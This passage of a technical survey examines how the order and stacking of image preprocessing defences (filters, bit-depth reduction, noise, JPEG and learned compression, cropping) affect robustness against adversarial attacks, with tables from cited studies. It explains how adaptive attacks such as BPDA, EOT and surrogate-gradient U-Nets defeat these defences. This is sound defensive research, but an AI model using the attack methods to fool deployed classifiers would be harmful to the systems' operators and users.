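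A median filter commutes with bit-depth reduction if its window contains an odd number of pixels. Rounding can make two values equal but never reverses their order, so the value in the middle of the ranking stays in the middle. A mean filter lacks this property. Take three neighbouring pixels with values 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and round to one bit with a cutoff at 0.5:

| Filter | Filter, then round | Round, then filter |
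|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.53, which rounds to 1 | 0, 0, 1, with a mean of 0.33 |
| Median | 0.4, which rounds to 0 | 0, 0, 1, with a median of 0 |

With an even number of pixels, the median is usually the average of the two middle values, so the order of median filtering and rounding matters again. The median of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9 is 0.6, which rounds to 1. Rounding first gives 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a median of 0.5.

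Bit-depth reduction treats each value independently, so it gives the same result before or after any operation that only moves or selects pixels. These operations include flips, crops and nearest-neighbour resizing, which copies one original pixel for each new one.

If two stages commute, both orders have the same adversarial examples. Their measured robust accuracy can still differ, because an attack using BPDA may compute different approximate gradients for the two orders. Any such difference comes from the attack, so a tester could use it to check whether the attack is strong enough.

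When two stages don't commute, such as a mean blur and rounding, their order changes the image the model receives. Rounding last leaves only the coarse levels, while blurring last brings back values between them. The order also affects the jumps at the rounding thresholds. With rounding to three bits, a pixel that crosses a threshold jumps by about 36 on the 0–255 scale. A 3×3 mean applied afterwards spreads this jump over nine pixels, at about 4 each. If the mean comes first, a single altered pixel rarely pushes an average across a threshold, but when it does, the model receives the full jump of 36.

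### What the order does to added noise

Applying a 3×3 mean filter after adding noise cuts the noise's standard deviation to a third, because averaging nine independent random numbers divides their standard deviation by the square root of nine. The noise that Stalder and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would fall from a standard deviation of 46 levels to about 15. If the noise is added after the filter, its standard deviation stays at 46 levels.

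For a linear filter $F$, such as a mean or Gaussian blur, a perturbation $a$ and noise $n$, the two orders give

$$F(x+a+n) = F(x) + F(a) + F(n), \qquad F(x+a)+n = F(x)+F(a)+n .$$

The filtered image and the filtered perturbation are the same whether noise is added before or after filtering, and only the noise differs. Adding noise first gives the classifier a cleaner image, while adding it last leaves the noise stronger relative to the remaining perturbation.

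How much this second effect helps depends on the perturbation. If the perturbation varies quickly from pixel to pixel, the blur removes nearly all of it and the full noise masks the rest. But an adaptive attacker can choose a perturbation that varies slowly, which the blur leaves almost intact. The extra noise then helps little, because blurring after adding the noise would also have preserved the slowly varying part of the noise.

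### Noise before rounding

Adding noise before one-bit rounding weakens the attack that uses near-grey values of 0.49 and 0.51 to control the rounded output. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, a pixel of 0.49 comes out white 46% of the time and a pixel of 0.51 does so 54% of the time, so the attacker controls each pixel only slightly. A dark pixel that the attacker moves from 0.1 to 0.13 still comes out black more than 99.9% of the time. If the noise is added after the rounding, the rounding has already produced the attacker's picture at full contrast, and the noise only makes it grainy.

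Adding noise before rounding is a form of dithering, a technique that preserves shades of grey on average when only a few levels are available. Zhang and Liang (2019) use it as a defence in *Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization*. They add Gaussian noise to every pixel and then replace the pixel with the nearest of a few colours sampled from the image. Most pixels lie close to one of these colours and are still replaced by it when an attacker changes them slightly.

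Their mathematical argument needs the noise to come first. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how easily an observer could tell two random distributions apart. For a clean image $x$ and an attacked image $x'$ with the same Gaussian noise, the divergence is

$$D = \frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each value. Processing both noisy images in the same way cannot increase $D$, a result known as the data processing inequality. Discretising after the noise can therefore only make the two harder to tell apart. A small enough $D$ guarantees that the classifier's most likely answer stays the same. The classifier's margin, the probability of the right label minus that of the likeliest wrong one, falls by at most $\sqrt{2D}$.

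In the settings Zhang and Liang used for handwritten digits, with noise of 0.15 and a budget of 0.1, each pixel contributes up to 0.22 to the divergence with noise alone. If the two available colours are fixed at 0 and 1, discretising after adding the noise reduces this to about 0.0025 for a black pixel, but only to about 0.14 for a mid-grey one. If rounding came first, an attacker could change a pixel's rounded value from 0 to 1 by pushing it from 0.45 to 0.55. That pixel would then contribute 22, a hundred times more than with noise alone.

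Zhang and Liang tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet images against an adaptive attacker. The attack took ten PGD steps, averaged 100 gradients per step and replaced the choice of colour with a smooth approximation. The attack budgets are in levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Defence | Budget 1 | Budget 2 | Budget 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| Rounding to 2 bits | 20.4% | 8.7% | 3.4% |
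| Noise | 57.3% | 29.9% | 11.4% |
| Noise, then discretisation | 56.0% | 46.0% | 29.4% |

Adding discretisation to noise doesn't improve accuracy at the smallest budget, but raises it by 18 points at the largest. Discretisation alone leaves accuracy very low. At a budget of 4, the accuracy of a smooth version of the defence fell from 30.5% to 15.9% when Zhang and Liang replaced the colours taken from the image with eight fixed ones. This fits the explanation that the defence works by keeping pixels away from thresholds.

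The attack ran for only ten steps, so these robust accuracy figures may be too high. The defence also lowers clean accuracy, which fell from 97.1% to 88.6% in a separate test with half the noise, ten colours instead of five, and an adversarially trained classifier. Zhang and Liang did not test rounding before noise, so only the argument about divergence supports their order.

### Dithering followed by a blur

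Floyd–Steinberg dithering, which needs no random noise, rounds each pixel in turn and passes the rounding error on to neighbours it has not yet reached. For example, if five pixels in a row have the value 0.4 and, for simplicity, the whole error passes to the right, the first pixel rounds to 0 and passes on 0.4. The second becomes 0.8, rounds to 1 and passes on −0.2. The next three round to 0, 1 and 0. The output 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 averages 0.4, whereas plain rounding would give five zeros.

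A blur after dithering can therefore recover much of the original shading. A blur after plain rounding cannot, because the shading has gone. Belousov and colleagues tested both combinations on DINOv2 under the static SIA attack:

| Stage | Clean, no blur | Clean, blur after | SIA, no blur | SIA, blur after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 94.89% | 90.83% | 0.39% | 69.72% |
| Rounding to 2 levels | 61.86% | 63.96% | 54.65% | 62.52% |
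| Dithering to 2 levels | 27.52% | 89.25% | 27.79% | 80.21% |
| Rounding to 3 levels | 85.85% | 76.41% | 65.66% | 73.39% |
| Dithering to 3 levels | 91.74% | 90.83% | 75.23% | 79.55% |

With two-level dithering alone, the model's clean accuracy is only 27.52%, but adding a blur after the dithering gives the highest accuracy under attack in the table. The blur always came after the dithering in these experiments. Blurring first would send the dot pattern straight to the model, so clean accuracy with two levels would probably stay close to 27.52%.

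Blurring an image after dithering does not help every model. On the largest of the three DINOv2 models that Belousov and colleagues tested, adding a blur after three-level dithering lowered the image-retrieval score under SIA from 88.85% to 83.18%. They suggest that larger models tolerate the dithering dots, and that the blur removes detail they could use.

These gains are less certain against an adaptive attacker. Belousov and colleagues also ran a version of SIA that rounds the image during the attack and passes gradients straight through the rounding. Accuracy with three-level dithering and a blur fell only from 79.55% to 77.33%, while accuracy with four-level dithering and no blur fell from 55.44% to 45.87%. They credit the blur as a second line of defence. However, the attack as they describe it models only the rounding and not the blur, which is differentiable and would be easy to include.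 Half of their attack settings also rounded the image at every step, which weakened the attack so much that even the undefended model kept 91.61% accuracy.

### Noise and a bilateral filter in both orders

Few published experiments run the same fixed stages in more than one order. Stalder and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, training and testing a separate network for each order.

| Dataset and order | Clean | FGSM | L∞ | EOT | L2 | C&W | TABPDA |
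|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise then filter | 67.9% | 33.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% | 47.2% | – |
| CIFAR-10, filter then noise | 67.5% | 30.8% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% | 41.8% | – |
| Imagenet10, noise then filter | 86.6% | 46.0% | 37.9% | 37.1% | – | – | 39.0% |
| Imagenet10, filter then noise | 85.5% | 44.8% | 39.8% | 39.1% | – | – | 40.4% |

On CIFAR-10, adding noise before filtering does better under all five attacks, by 3.1 to 8.4 points. The reported spreads are at most 1.7 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. On Imagenet10, filtering first does better under three of the four attacks, but by no more than 2.0 points, with spreads of about two to three points, so these results don't show that either order is better.

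Stalder and colleagues expected adding noise before filtering to help clean accuracy, because the filter would remove some of the noise. The gain on CIFAR-10 was only 0.4 points, perhaps because the bilateral filter removes little noise of this strength. Two neighbouring pixels with independent noise of 46 levels typically differ by about 65, while the filter's tolerance is 25 on the first pass and 13 afterwards. A neighbour that differs by 65 keeps only about 4% of its weight on the first pass.

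The filter used on Imagenet10 is close to a plain mean. If it runs after the noise is added, its ten passes together would cut the noise from about 81 levels to about 8. With the filter first, the noise reaches the network undiminished. This tenfold difference changed clean accuracy by only 1.1 points, probably because each network had learned to handle the kind of input it received.

Part of the difference on CIFAR-10 may come from the attacks. When the filter comes first, its input is the same for every noise draw, so its derivatives are too. When noise comes first, each draw changes the filter's weights in all ten passes, so a gradient from one draw is a poor guide to the next. The results fit this explanation. With the filter first, the ten-step L∞ attack does more damage than single-step FGSM (28.1% against 30.8%), as it should, but with noise first it does less. The advantage of noise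 first is also largest under the L∞ attack, which uses a single draw per step, and shrinks from 8.4 points to 3.8 under the EOT attack. The EOT attack uses only two draws per step, so it might still understate the damage.

TABPDA is better suited to defences that filter before adding noise, because the noise-free filtered image it uses is then exactly the average of what the network receives. If the noise is added first, that image only approximates the average. A CIFAR-10 comparison using both TABPDA with many steps and an EOT attack with many more draws would show how much of the advantage remains.

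### The theoretical argument about order

Stalder and colleagues also tried to derive the better order from their geometric model. For noise first, they give the ball that withstands the noise a volume of $V_a - V_\varphi$, where $V_\varphi$ is the volume spent on the tube that gets past the filter. For the filter first, they give the ball

$$(V_a - V_\varphi)\,|J|^{-1},$$

where $|J|$ is the determinant of the filter's derivative matrix. They take $|J|^{-1}$ to be below 1 because the filter shrinks deviations. The ball would then be smaller with the filter first, and the noise would be more likely to carry the image out of it.

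But $|J|^{-1}$ is above 1. The determinant is the product of the factors by which the filter scales each direction. For example, a filter that halves deviations in two directions has a determinant of 1/4, so the inverse is 4. With the correct value, the formula gives a larger ball for the filter-first order and so favours noise first, the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

The formula also seems to apply the factor to the wrong order. For small deviations, the network receives $x + Ja + J\varepsilon$ if the noise $\varepsilon$ comes first and $x + Ja + \varepsilon$ if the filter comes first. The network misclassifies the same images in both cases, but when the noise comes first, the filter also shrinks the noise. If the filter halves the noise, the effect is the same as doubling the radius of the ball, which multiplies its volume by $|J|^{-1}$. The factor therefore belongs to the noise-first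 order. The two mistakes cancel, so the idealised model still favours filtering first against attacks.

The CIFAR-10 results suggest the opposite. Stalder and colleagues say that the theory cannot settle the order, because the noise may also cause a network to misclassify an image. The approximation is also doubtful here. It assumes small deviations, but the CIFAR-10 noise is large enough to change the bilateral filter's weights, so a fixed matrix $J$ describes the filter poorly.

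### Filters, resizing and cropping

Most image systems already crop and resize their inputs, so a defender also has to decide whether to put a filter before or after these steps. The order changes how much of the photograph a filter of a given size covers. If the system shrinks a photograph by a factor of four in each dimension, a 3×3 blur covers less than one pixel of the final image when applied before shrinking, but an area of 12×12 original pixels when applied afterwards.

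A median filter can work much better before a resize than after it. Suppose every pixel has the value 50 and an attacker sets one pixel in each 4×4 block to 255, in a regular grid. A 3×3 median filter at full size removes all of these pixels, because no window contains more than one. If the system first shrinks the image by averaging each block, every pixel becomes about 63, and a median filter can't remove this uniform shift. Bit-depth reduction needs to come after such a resize if the model should receive only coarse levels, because averaging rounded values produces intermediate values again.

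Zhang and Liang shrank images of handwritten digits before adding noise and discretising, then enlarged the result. They shrank each image by keeping the largest value in each small window, which cannot increase an L-infinity perturbation. At a budget of 0.1, this reduced each image from 784 pixels to 49. Their bound adds up the divergence over all pixels, so having fewer pixels tightened it and raised the guaranteed accuracy, but accuracy under the actual attack fell. The true robust accuracy lies between the guarantee and the attack result, so the experiment does not show which version is safer.

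A second experiment with reordered stages, in *RAIN* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2020), combines a small random shift, in which pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the other, with random downsampling and upsampling. The downsampling keeps one random pixel from each 2×2 patch, and a neural network then enlarges the image and restores detail. Du and colleagues tried the shift before the downsampling, between the downsampling and upsampling, and after the upsampling. All three orders were more robust than the undefended classifier. The researchers chose the middle position because it had the highest clean accuracy, 92.9% of the images that the undefended classifier gets right.

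In this pipeline, a shift by an even number of pixels could come before or after the downsampling with the same range of results, because it moves whole 2×2 patches. The comparison also gives little evidence about adaptive attackers, because Du and colleagues claim resistance to EOT attacks only for RAIN combined with an adversarially trained classifier. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* reports that, against defences that draw a random order for each input, an attacker does better by holding the order fixed within each attack step.

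Cropping can disrupt an attack even when nobody intends it as a defence. Croft, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, attacked a face-recognition system that finds a face, crops the photograph around it and resizes the crop. The attacker knew the recognition model but not which face detector the system used. Replacing the expected detector with another one changed the crop and reduced the attack's success rate from almost 100% to as little as 22%. The interpolation method used for resizing made hardly any difference.

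Most of this protection disappeared when Croft and colleagues designed the attack to account for it, by averaging over crops from several detectors and several ways of resizing. In one case, the attack's success rate against an unexpected detector rose from 66% to 90%.

Croft and colleagues also found that the perturbation itself slightly moves the detected face region, which considerably weakened two of the three attacks even when the attacker had the right detector. A filter before the detector could move the crop in a similar way, on clean photographs as well as attacked ones, while a filter after the detector would not. They did not add filters in either position, so the effect on accuracy remains unmeasured.

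## Stacking blur, bit-depth reduction and compression

Two Gaussian blurs in a row give the same result as one wider blur. If their widths are $a$ and $b$, the equivalent single blur has width

$$\sqrt{a^2+b^2}.$$

Stacking two Gaussian blurs gives a defender no advantage over a single blur of the right width. A blur of width 3 followed by one of width 4 equals a single blur of width 5, apart from small differences near the image border. Adding a blur of width 1 to one of width 3 increases the width only to 3.16.

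### Filters that repeat each other's work

The formula follows from how a blur affects regular wave patterns. A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ multiplies the strength of a pattern that repeats every $p$ pixels by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2)$. Applying two blurs multiplies their factors, so their squared widths add. If each blur has a width of 1, a pattern that repeats every four pixels keeps 29% of its strength after one blur and 8% after two. A pattern that repeats every 16 pixels keeps 93% and then 86%, so the second blur, like the first, barely weakens it.

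Like blur, JPEG compression removes mainly fast patterns, though no simple formula describes how much the two overlap. Suppose a sharp texture gives the fastest pattern in an 8×8 block a coefficient of 200. JPEG at quality 75 keeps this pattern because its rounding step is only about 50. A blur of width 1 applied first shrinks the coefficient to about 0.1, so JPEG changes almost nothing when it rounds it to zero. But JPEG still adds its own errors by rounding the slow patterns that the blur left nearly intact.

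Blurring and JPEG compression also fail to remove the same perturbations. For example, a blur barely changes a large patch that has been brightened by 8 levels. JPEG preserves the change too, because the brightening shifts each block's average-brightness coefficient by 64, which is exactly eight quantisation steps at quality 75.

Bit-depth reduction overlaps less with blur and compression because its effect depends on the size of a change, not on how quickly the change varies across the image. It still doesn't reliably remove a perturbation that brightens a whole patch. With three bits, the levels are about 36 apart on the 0–255 scale, so in an area of varied shades, brightening every pixel by 8 pushes roughly 22% of them across a rounding threshold. Each of those pixels jumps by about 36, so the area is still 8 brighter on average. Blurring after the rounding smooths the jumps into something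 like the original brightened patch.

In Belousov and colleagues' DINOv2 results, putting three-level rounding before a blur raised accuracy under the static SIA attack by less than four points but lowered clean accuracy by more than 14.

A stack of overlapping filters should therefore be compared with a single filter at its best strength, since stronger filtering does not always help. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of a single JPEG stage in front of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, using images from Imagenette, a subset of ten easy ImageNet classes. Under an adaptive attack with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 9.4% at quality 95, rose to 21.8% at quality 15 and fell to 14.5% at quality 5. Stronger compression removes more of the perturbation but eventually destroys the picture too. Adding a second filter that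 removes the same kind of detail is like compressing more strongly, and may take the pipeline past the point where accuracy peaks.

### Cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting

Guo and colleagues combined three stages that work in different ways. Cropping takes 90×90 pieces from random places in a 224×224 image, enlarges them and averages the model's predictions. Total variance minimisation drops about half of the pixels at random and reconstructs the simplest image that agrees with the rest. If $M$ marks the pixels kept, the reconstruction $z$ solves

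$$\min_z \lVert M \odot (z-x)\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where $\mathrm{TV}$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and $\lambda$ sets how much smoothness matters. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5×5 patches of clean photographs. For each place it finds the ten most similar patches in a database of a million, and uses one of them at random.

Guo and colleagues' best-known result for combining cropping, total variance minimisation and quilting is 51.51% accuracy on ImageNet under DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly moves an image towards the nearest decision boundary. This was 6.6 points higher than the best single defence, cropping, which gave 44.92%. Total variance minimisation alone gave 44.69% and quilting alone 34.54%. The attacker was static but had access to the networks they had retrained on transformed images.

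In the experiment where they describe how they combined defences, Guo and colleagues gave the quilted image half of the vote and divided the other half among ten reconstructions from total variance minimisation. Neither quilting nor minimisation processed the other's output. They applied only cropping in series, taking ten random crops from each transformed image.

The gain in that experiment came from the attacker building perturbations for an ordinary ResNet-50 while the defender used one retrained on transformed images.

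| Attack | Quilting | Quilting and total variance | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.07% | 72.38% | 72.14% |
| FGSM | 65.45% | 65.70% | 66.65% |
| Iterative FGSM | 65.59% | 65.84% | 67.03% |
| DeepFool | 65.20% | 65.80% | 67.11% |
| C&W | 64.11% | 63.99% | 65.31% |

Using all three stages raised accuracy by one to two points under every attack, but it also raised clean accuracy by two points. The attacks lowered accuracy by 4.5 to 6.0 points with the quilting defence and by 5.0 to 6.8 points with the full combination. Averaging several predictions made the classifier better in general but did not reduce the accuracy lost to the perturbation.

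### Gradients through a chain of stages

Guo and colleagues considered the median filter a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They expected total variance minimisation and quilting to resist attacks better.

Athalye and colleagues attacked random cropping with EOT, bit-depth reduction and JPEG with BPDA, and total variance minimisation and quilting with both. The combined attack reduced accuracy to 0%. Combining the stages by a vote adds little protection against this approach, because the gradient of a weighted average is the weighted average of the gradients.

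A true pipeline makes the attacker work through the stages one after another. Let $z_i$ be the image after stage $i$, so that the model receives $z_k$. By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

$$\nabla_x L = J_1^{\top} J_2^{\top} \cdots J_k^{\top}\, \nabla_{z_k} L ,$$

where $J_i$ is the matrix of derivatives of stage $i$ at the image it actually receives. If one matrix in this product is zero, the whole product is zero. A single rounding step therefore hides the gradient of an entire stack, even if every other stage is a smooth blur.

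BPDA approximates the derivatives only of stages that block the gradient. For a blur followed by three-bit rounding and JPEG, the attacker runs all three real stages on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the attacker uses the exact derivative of the blur but passes the gradient unchanged through the rounding and JPEG stages. Treating the blur as the identity too would make the attack less effective, because the gradient would include high-frequency patterns that the blur removes, and the attacker would use part of the perturbation budget on them.

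Every stand-in introduces some error, and the errors build up. Suppose, for example, that each stand-in turns the gradient so that its cosine with the correct direction is 0.9, and that the errors are independent. The cosine is then about 0.59 after five stages, 0.35 after ten, and 0.005 after 50, which is barely better than a random direction. Accuracy under this attack would rise with every added stage even if adversarial examples were as common as before. Good stand-ins are even harder to find when the pipeline is random.

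An attacker can avoid the build-up by approximating the whole stack with a single network. In *Keep It Real*, a follow-up by the same team, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) trained a U-Net, a network that turns one image into another, to imitate a compression defence's output on clean and noisy images. Their attack used the real defence in the forward pass and the U-Net's gradients in the backward pass. They applied it to single compressors, but the method does not depend on how many stages the defence contains.

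### Repeated compression

The simplest way to build a long stack is to repeat one stage. In the first of their two papers, Räber and colleagues compressed and decompressed each image up to 50 times. They tested JPEG and two learned compressors, ELIC and HiFiC, which are neural networks that encode an image compactly and rebuild it.

With a single round of compression, accuracy was much lower when the attacker took the compressor into account. Under iterative FGSM, a close relative of PGD, with a budget of 8/255, ResNet-50 with JPEG classified 98.5% of Imagenette images correctly against a static attacker, but only 21.0% when the attack's gradients passed through the compressor. Accuracy fell from 98.1% to 29.3% with ELIC and from 96.2% to 20.1% with HiFiC.

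In all the repeated-compression tests, the attack computed gradients through every round, so it was nominally adaptive. The learned compressors seem to have run at gentler settings in these tests than in the single-round comparison.

| Rounds | JPEG, clean | JPEG, attacked | ELIC, clean | ELIC, attacked | HiFiC, clean | HiFiC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | 21.1% | 99.8% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 16.2% |
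| 3 | 99.4% | 75.4% | 99.7% | 15.5% | 99.0% | 21.1% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 92.7% | 99.8% | 23.1% | 98.9% | 28.4% |
| 7 | 99.4% | 96.1% | 99.8% | 41.0% | 98.7% | 38.5% |

Räber and colleagues concluded at the time that repetition makes compression a much stronger defence. The results in the JPEG column look suspicious, though, because repeating JPEG at the same quality changes an image very little. After the first round, every coefficient is already a multiple of its step size, so the next round leaves nearly all of them unchanged. Clean accuracy was the same after two rounds as after 50. If the later rounds barely change the image, they can't remove much of a perturbation either, so the rise from 21% to 96% must have another cause.

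It probably comes from the way the attack computes its gradient. JPEG needs a smooth substitute for rounding before gradients can pass through it. Richard Shin and Dawn Song, who showed in 2017 that a differentiable version of JPEG lets an attacker bypass the defence, used

$$\mathrm{round}(z) + \big(z-\mathrm{round}(z)\big)^3 .$$

If $r$ is the distance from $z$ to the nearest whole number, the derivative of this function is $3r^2$. The output lies $r^3$ from the whole number, so the second round has a derivative of $3r^6$ and the third has a derivative of $3r^{18}$. A coefficient with $r = 0.4$ passes back four times as much gradient as one with $r = 0.2$ after one round, 256 times as much after two, and about 67 million times as much after three.

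Iterative FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so shrinking the gradient evenly would not affect it. When the gradient shrinks this unevenly, however, only a handful of coefficients near a rounding threshold determine the direction of the attack. This calculation leaves out colour conversion and other steps between rounds, but it fits the results for JPEG, where accuracy under attack rose from 36.8% at the second round to 75.4% at the third.

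Räber and colleagues tested the earlier claim in *Keep It Real* by using fewer rounds in the attack than in the defence. They ran PGD on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| JPEG rounds in the attack | JPEG rounds in the defence | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 67.92% | 69.92% |
| 10 | 50 | 58.76% | 69.92% |
| 5 | 50 | 43.56% | 69.92% |
| 1 | 50 | 7.10% | 69.92% |
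| 1 | 1 | 5.50% | 71.54% |
| 25 | 0 | 78.94% | 80.64% |

An attacker who treats the defence as one round instead of 50 cuts accuracy from 67.92% to 7.10%. The other 49 rounds add at most 1.6 points over a single round, and they reduce clean accuracy by the same amount. The clearest evidence of a broken attack is in the last row, where perturbations computed through 25 rounds of JPEG hardly affected an undefended classifier.

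The case is less clear for ELIC and HiFiC. Repeated learned compression does change the image, and at strong settings the damage is visible after three rounds. HiFiC at its lowest quality lost clean accuracy so quickly that Räber and colleagues considered it unusable in a stack. Neither paper reports the shortened attack for these two compressors, but for CRDR, a newer learned compressor, the best attack on a repeated defence again used fewer rounds than the defence.

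### Denoising and then compressing

Two different learned stages might complement each other better than copies of one stage. In *Mitigating Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks via Denoising and Compression*, Mahfuz, Sahay and El Gamal (2021) put a denoising autoencoder in front of a compressing one. They trained the denoiser on examples of known attacks and the compressor only on clean images, hoping that the compressor would remove perturbations the denoiser wasn't trained on. For CIFAR-10, the compressor reduces each image from 32×32 to 16×16 pixels, and the classifier uses the smaller version. Denoising always comes before compression, and the paper's numbered "orders" refer only to the sequence in which the components are trained.

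The table gives accuracy under PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25, about half the usual budget for CIFAR-10. The adaptive attacker computes gradients through whichever defence is in use. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, static | CIFAR-10, adaptive | Fashion-MNIST, adaptive | Handwritten digits, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.44% | 39.47% | 39.47% | 55.85% | 97.42% |
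| Denoiser | 88.59% | 85.92% | 57.00% | 63.46% | 53.46% |
| Compressor | 84.66% | 83.71% | 57.30% | 77.46% | 91.87% |
| Denoiser, then compressor | 84.66% | 83.89% | 61.97% | 73.72% | 29.07% |

The denoiser alone does better than the denoiser and compressor together, both on clean images and against the static attacker, because the compressor damages the images without adding any protection.

Against an adaptive attacker on CIFAR-10, the pair beats the better single stage by 4.7 points. This is a real advantage if the attack is equally strong in all cases, but it is far smaller than the gain expected if the two stages worked independently. Adding the separate gains predicts 74.8% accuracy, and the rule of independent failures predicts 69.7%. Under the C&W attack, which has no fixed budget, accuracy is 9.01% for the pair and 8.87% for the compressor alone.

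On Fashion-MNIST the pair does worse than the compressor alone. On handwritten digits its accuracy is only 29.07%, while the undefended classifier keeps 97.42%. The perturbation budget there is little more than two levels per pixel, which is too small to reduce the classifier's accuracy much by itself, so the denoiser must be enlarging some of the changes.

Under the chain rule, a stage placed in front of a sound defence can make the whole pipeline easier to attack. A blur multiplies every pattern by a factor of at most 1, but a neural network can have derivatives far above 1 in some directions, and an adaptive attacker will look for those directions. Mahfuz and colleagues trained the denoiser to reconstruct clean images from attacked ones, and nothing in that objective limits how much its output changes under a perturbation absent from its training.

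Mahfuz and colleagues accept that their defences fail when the attacker knows which one is in use. They propose keeping several and choosing among them at random, so that the attacker does not know which to expect, but this does not make any single defence stronger.

### Whether realistic reconstructions are harder to attack

Most compression defences fail against a good enough attack, but *Keep It Real* argues that realistic compression is an exception. A compressor has to discard detail, and a conventional one leaves blur or visible artefacts in its place. A realistic compressor replaces the lost detail with invented detail that looks natural, such as leaves on a tree whose real leaves it has not stored.

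Räber and colleagues distinguish two measures of quality. Distortion is the average difference between an image and its own reconstruction. Realism compares whole collections of images:

$$\mathcal{R} = -d(p_{\hat{X}}, p_X),$$

where $p_X$ is the distribution of natural images, $p_{\hat{X}}$ that of reconstructions, and $d$ measures how far apart the two are. A reconstruction can be realistic without being accurate. Designers of learned compressors train them to minimise

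$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rate}} + \lambda \mathcal{D} - \beta \mathcal{R},$$

which weighs file size, distortion $\mathcal{D}$ and realism against each other. CRDR lets the user change $\beta$ without retraining, so Räber and colleagues could vary realism within one compressor. HiFiC serves as the realistic counterpart of an older compressor called Hyperprior.

The attacks targeted ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One of the two adaptive attacks in the table takes its gradients from the compressor itself, and the other takes them from the U-Net that imitates it.

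| Compressor | Clean | Static PGD | PGD, compressor's gradients | PGD, U-Net's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 27.16% | 78.72% | 0.02% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 56.84% | 6.65% | 7.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 60.76% | 5.19% | 0.24% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 57.59% | 9.01% | 4.98% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.14% | 8.60% | 12.12% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 57.36% | 23.92% | 26.64% |

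Hyperprior is a clear example of gradient masking. An attacker who uses its gradients achieves nothing, while one who ignores the defence altogether reduces accuracy to 27.16%. When Räber and colleagues replaced its gradient with a random vector, accuracy under a 400-step attack barely changed, from 79.18% to 78.74%. The defence collapses when the attacker uses the U-Net's gradients instead.

CRDR with high realism does best under both adaptive attacks, but the table overstates its robustness because the attack with the compressor's own gradients ran for only ten steps. In a longer test on 5,000 images, 400 steps reduced its accuracy from 24.36% to 6.46%, and that of the low-realism version from 8.56% to 1.52%. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy after 400 steps was 19.22% with high realism and 7.68% with low realism. Realism still helps in these tests, although most images are misclassified either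 way.

Part of the advantage is better clean accuracy, since the low-realism version already fails on more than half of unattacked images. This does not explain all of it, because at 4/255 the realistic version keeps 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism version.

Räber and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that masking is not responsible. With a budget of 16/255 and 400 steps, PGD reduces even the realistic version to 1.30%, so the gradients carry useful information. The U-Net's gradients, which should help if the real ones were misleading, are slightly less effective at 8/255. They also measured the roughness of the loss surface around attacked images, since a jagged surface makes gradients unreliable. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.334 with low realism and 0.316 with high realism, so realism did not make the surface rougher.

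These tests make it unlikely that realism adds masking, but they do not rule out masking in CRDR. The bare classifier's figure was 0.054, about a sixth of either value. An attack that succeeds at a large budget can also miss adversarial examples within a small one, where it has to follow the gradient more accurately. Räber and colleagues take the success of shortened attacks on repeated CRDR as a sign of some remaining masking. They did not run a gradient-free attack such as Square Attack, which would provide an independent check.

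Realistic compression reduced the accuracy of classifiers that were already robust. Räber and colleagues applied CRDR to the inputs of eleven leading adversarially trained ImageNet models. Under PGD with a budget of 4/255, all eleven lost between 3.9 and 6.0 points of accuracy, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.7 points. Stalder and colleagues found the opposite for noise and a bilateral filter on CIFAR-10, but they trained their networks with the pre-processing in place, whereas Räber and colleagues added CRDR to models that were already trained. Räber and colleagues suggest that compression may discard features that robust models rely on.

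### The same gap in control agents

The same pattern for simple filters appears in recent work on robots and other control systems. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) attacked the camera images of world-model agents, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use these predictions to choose actions. An error in one image can persist because the agent carries its estimate of the situation forward to the next step.

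They tried JPEG, a median filter and Gaussian noise one at a time, on eight simulated tasks. Their measure of success is the share of the lost performance that a defence wins back:

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \frac{R_{\text{defended}} - R_{\text{attacked}}}{R_{\text{clean}} - R_{\text{attacked}}} .$$

A value of 1 means full recovery, 0 means no benefit, and a negative value means the defence made things worse. Zhang and colleagues computed it for static attackers and for adaptive attackers using BPDA and EOT, and defined the adaptive gap as the difference between the two.

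JPEG and the median filter recovered the most against static attackers but also had the larger gaps, since an attacker can easily model a fixed transformation. Noise had a small gap only because it recovered little, and its recovery was sometimes negative. A small gap therefore indicates a good defence only when recovery is also high.

The benefit also depended on the task. Pre-processing helped most when a robot arm had to slide a plate and least when the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The large shapes in the plate task remain recognisable after filtering, but Zhang and colleagues suggest that the filters blur the thin pole, whose exact angle the agent needs. A second smoothing stage would probably blur it further, though they did not test stacked defences.

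## Adding noise and then removing it: denoisers, diffusion models and certified guarantees

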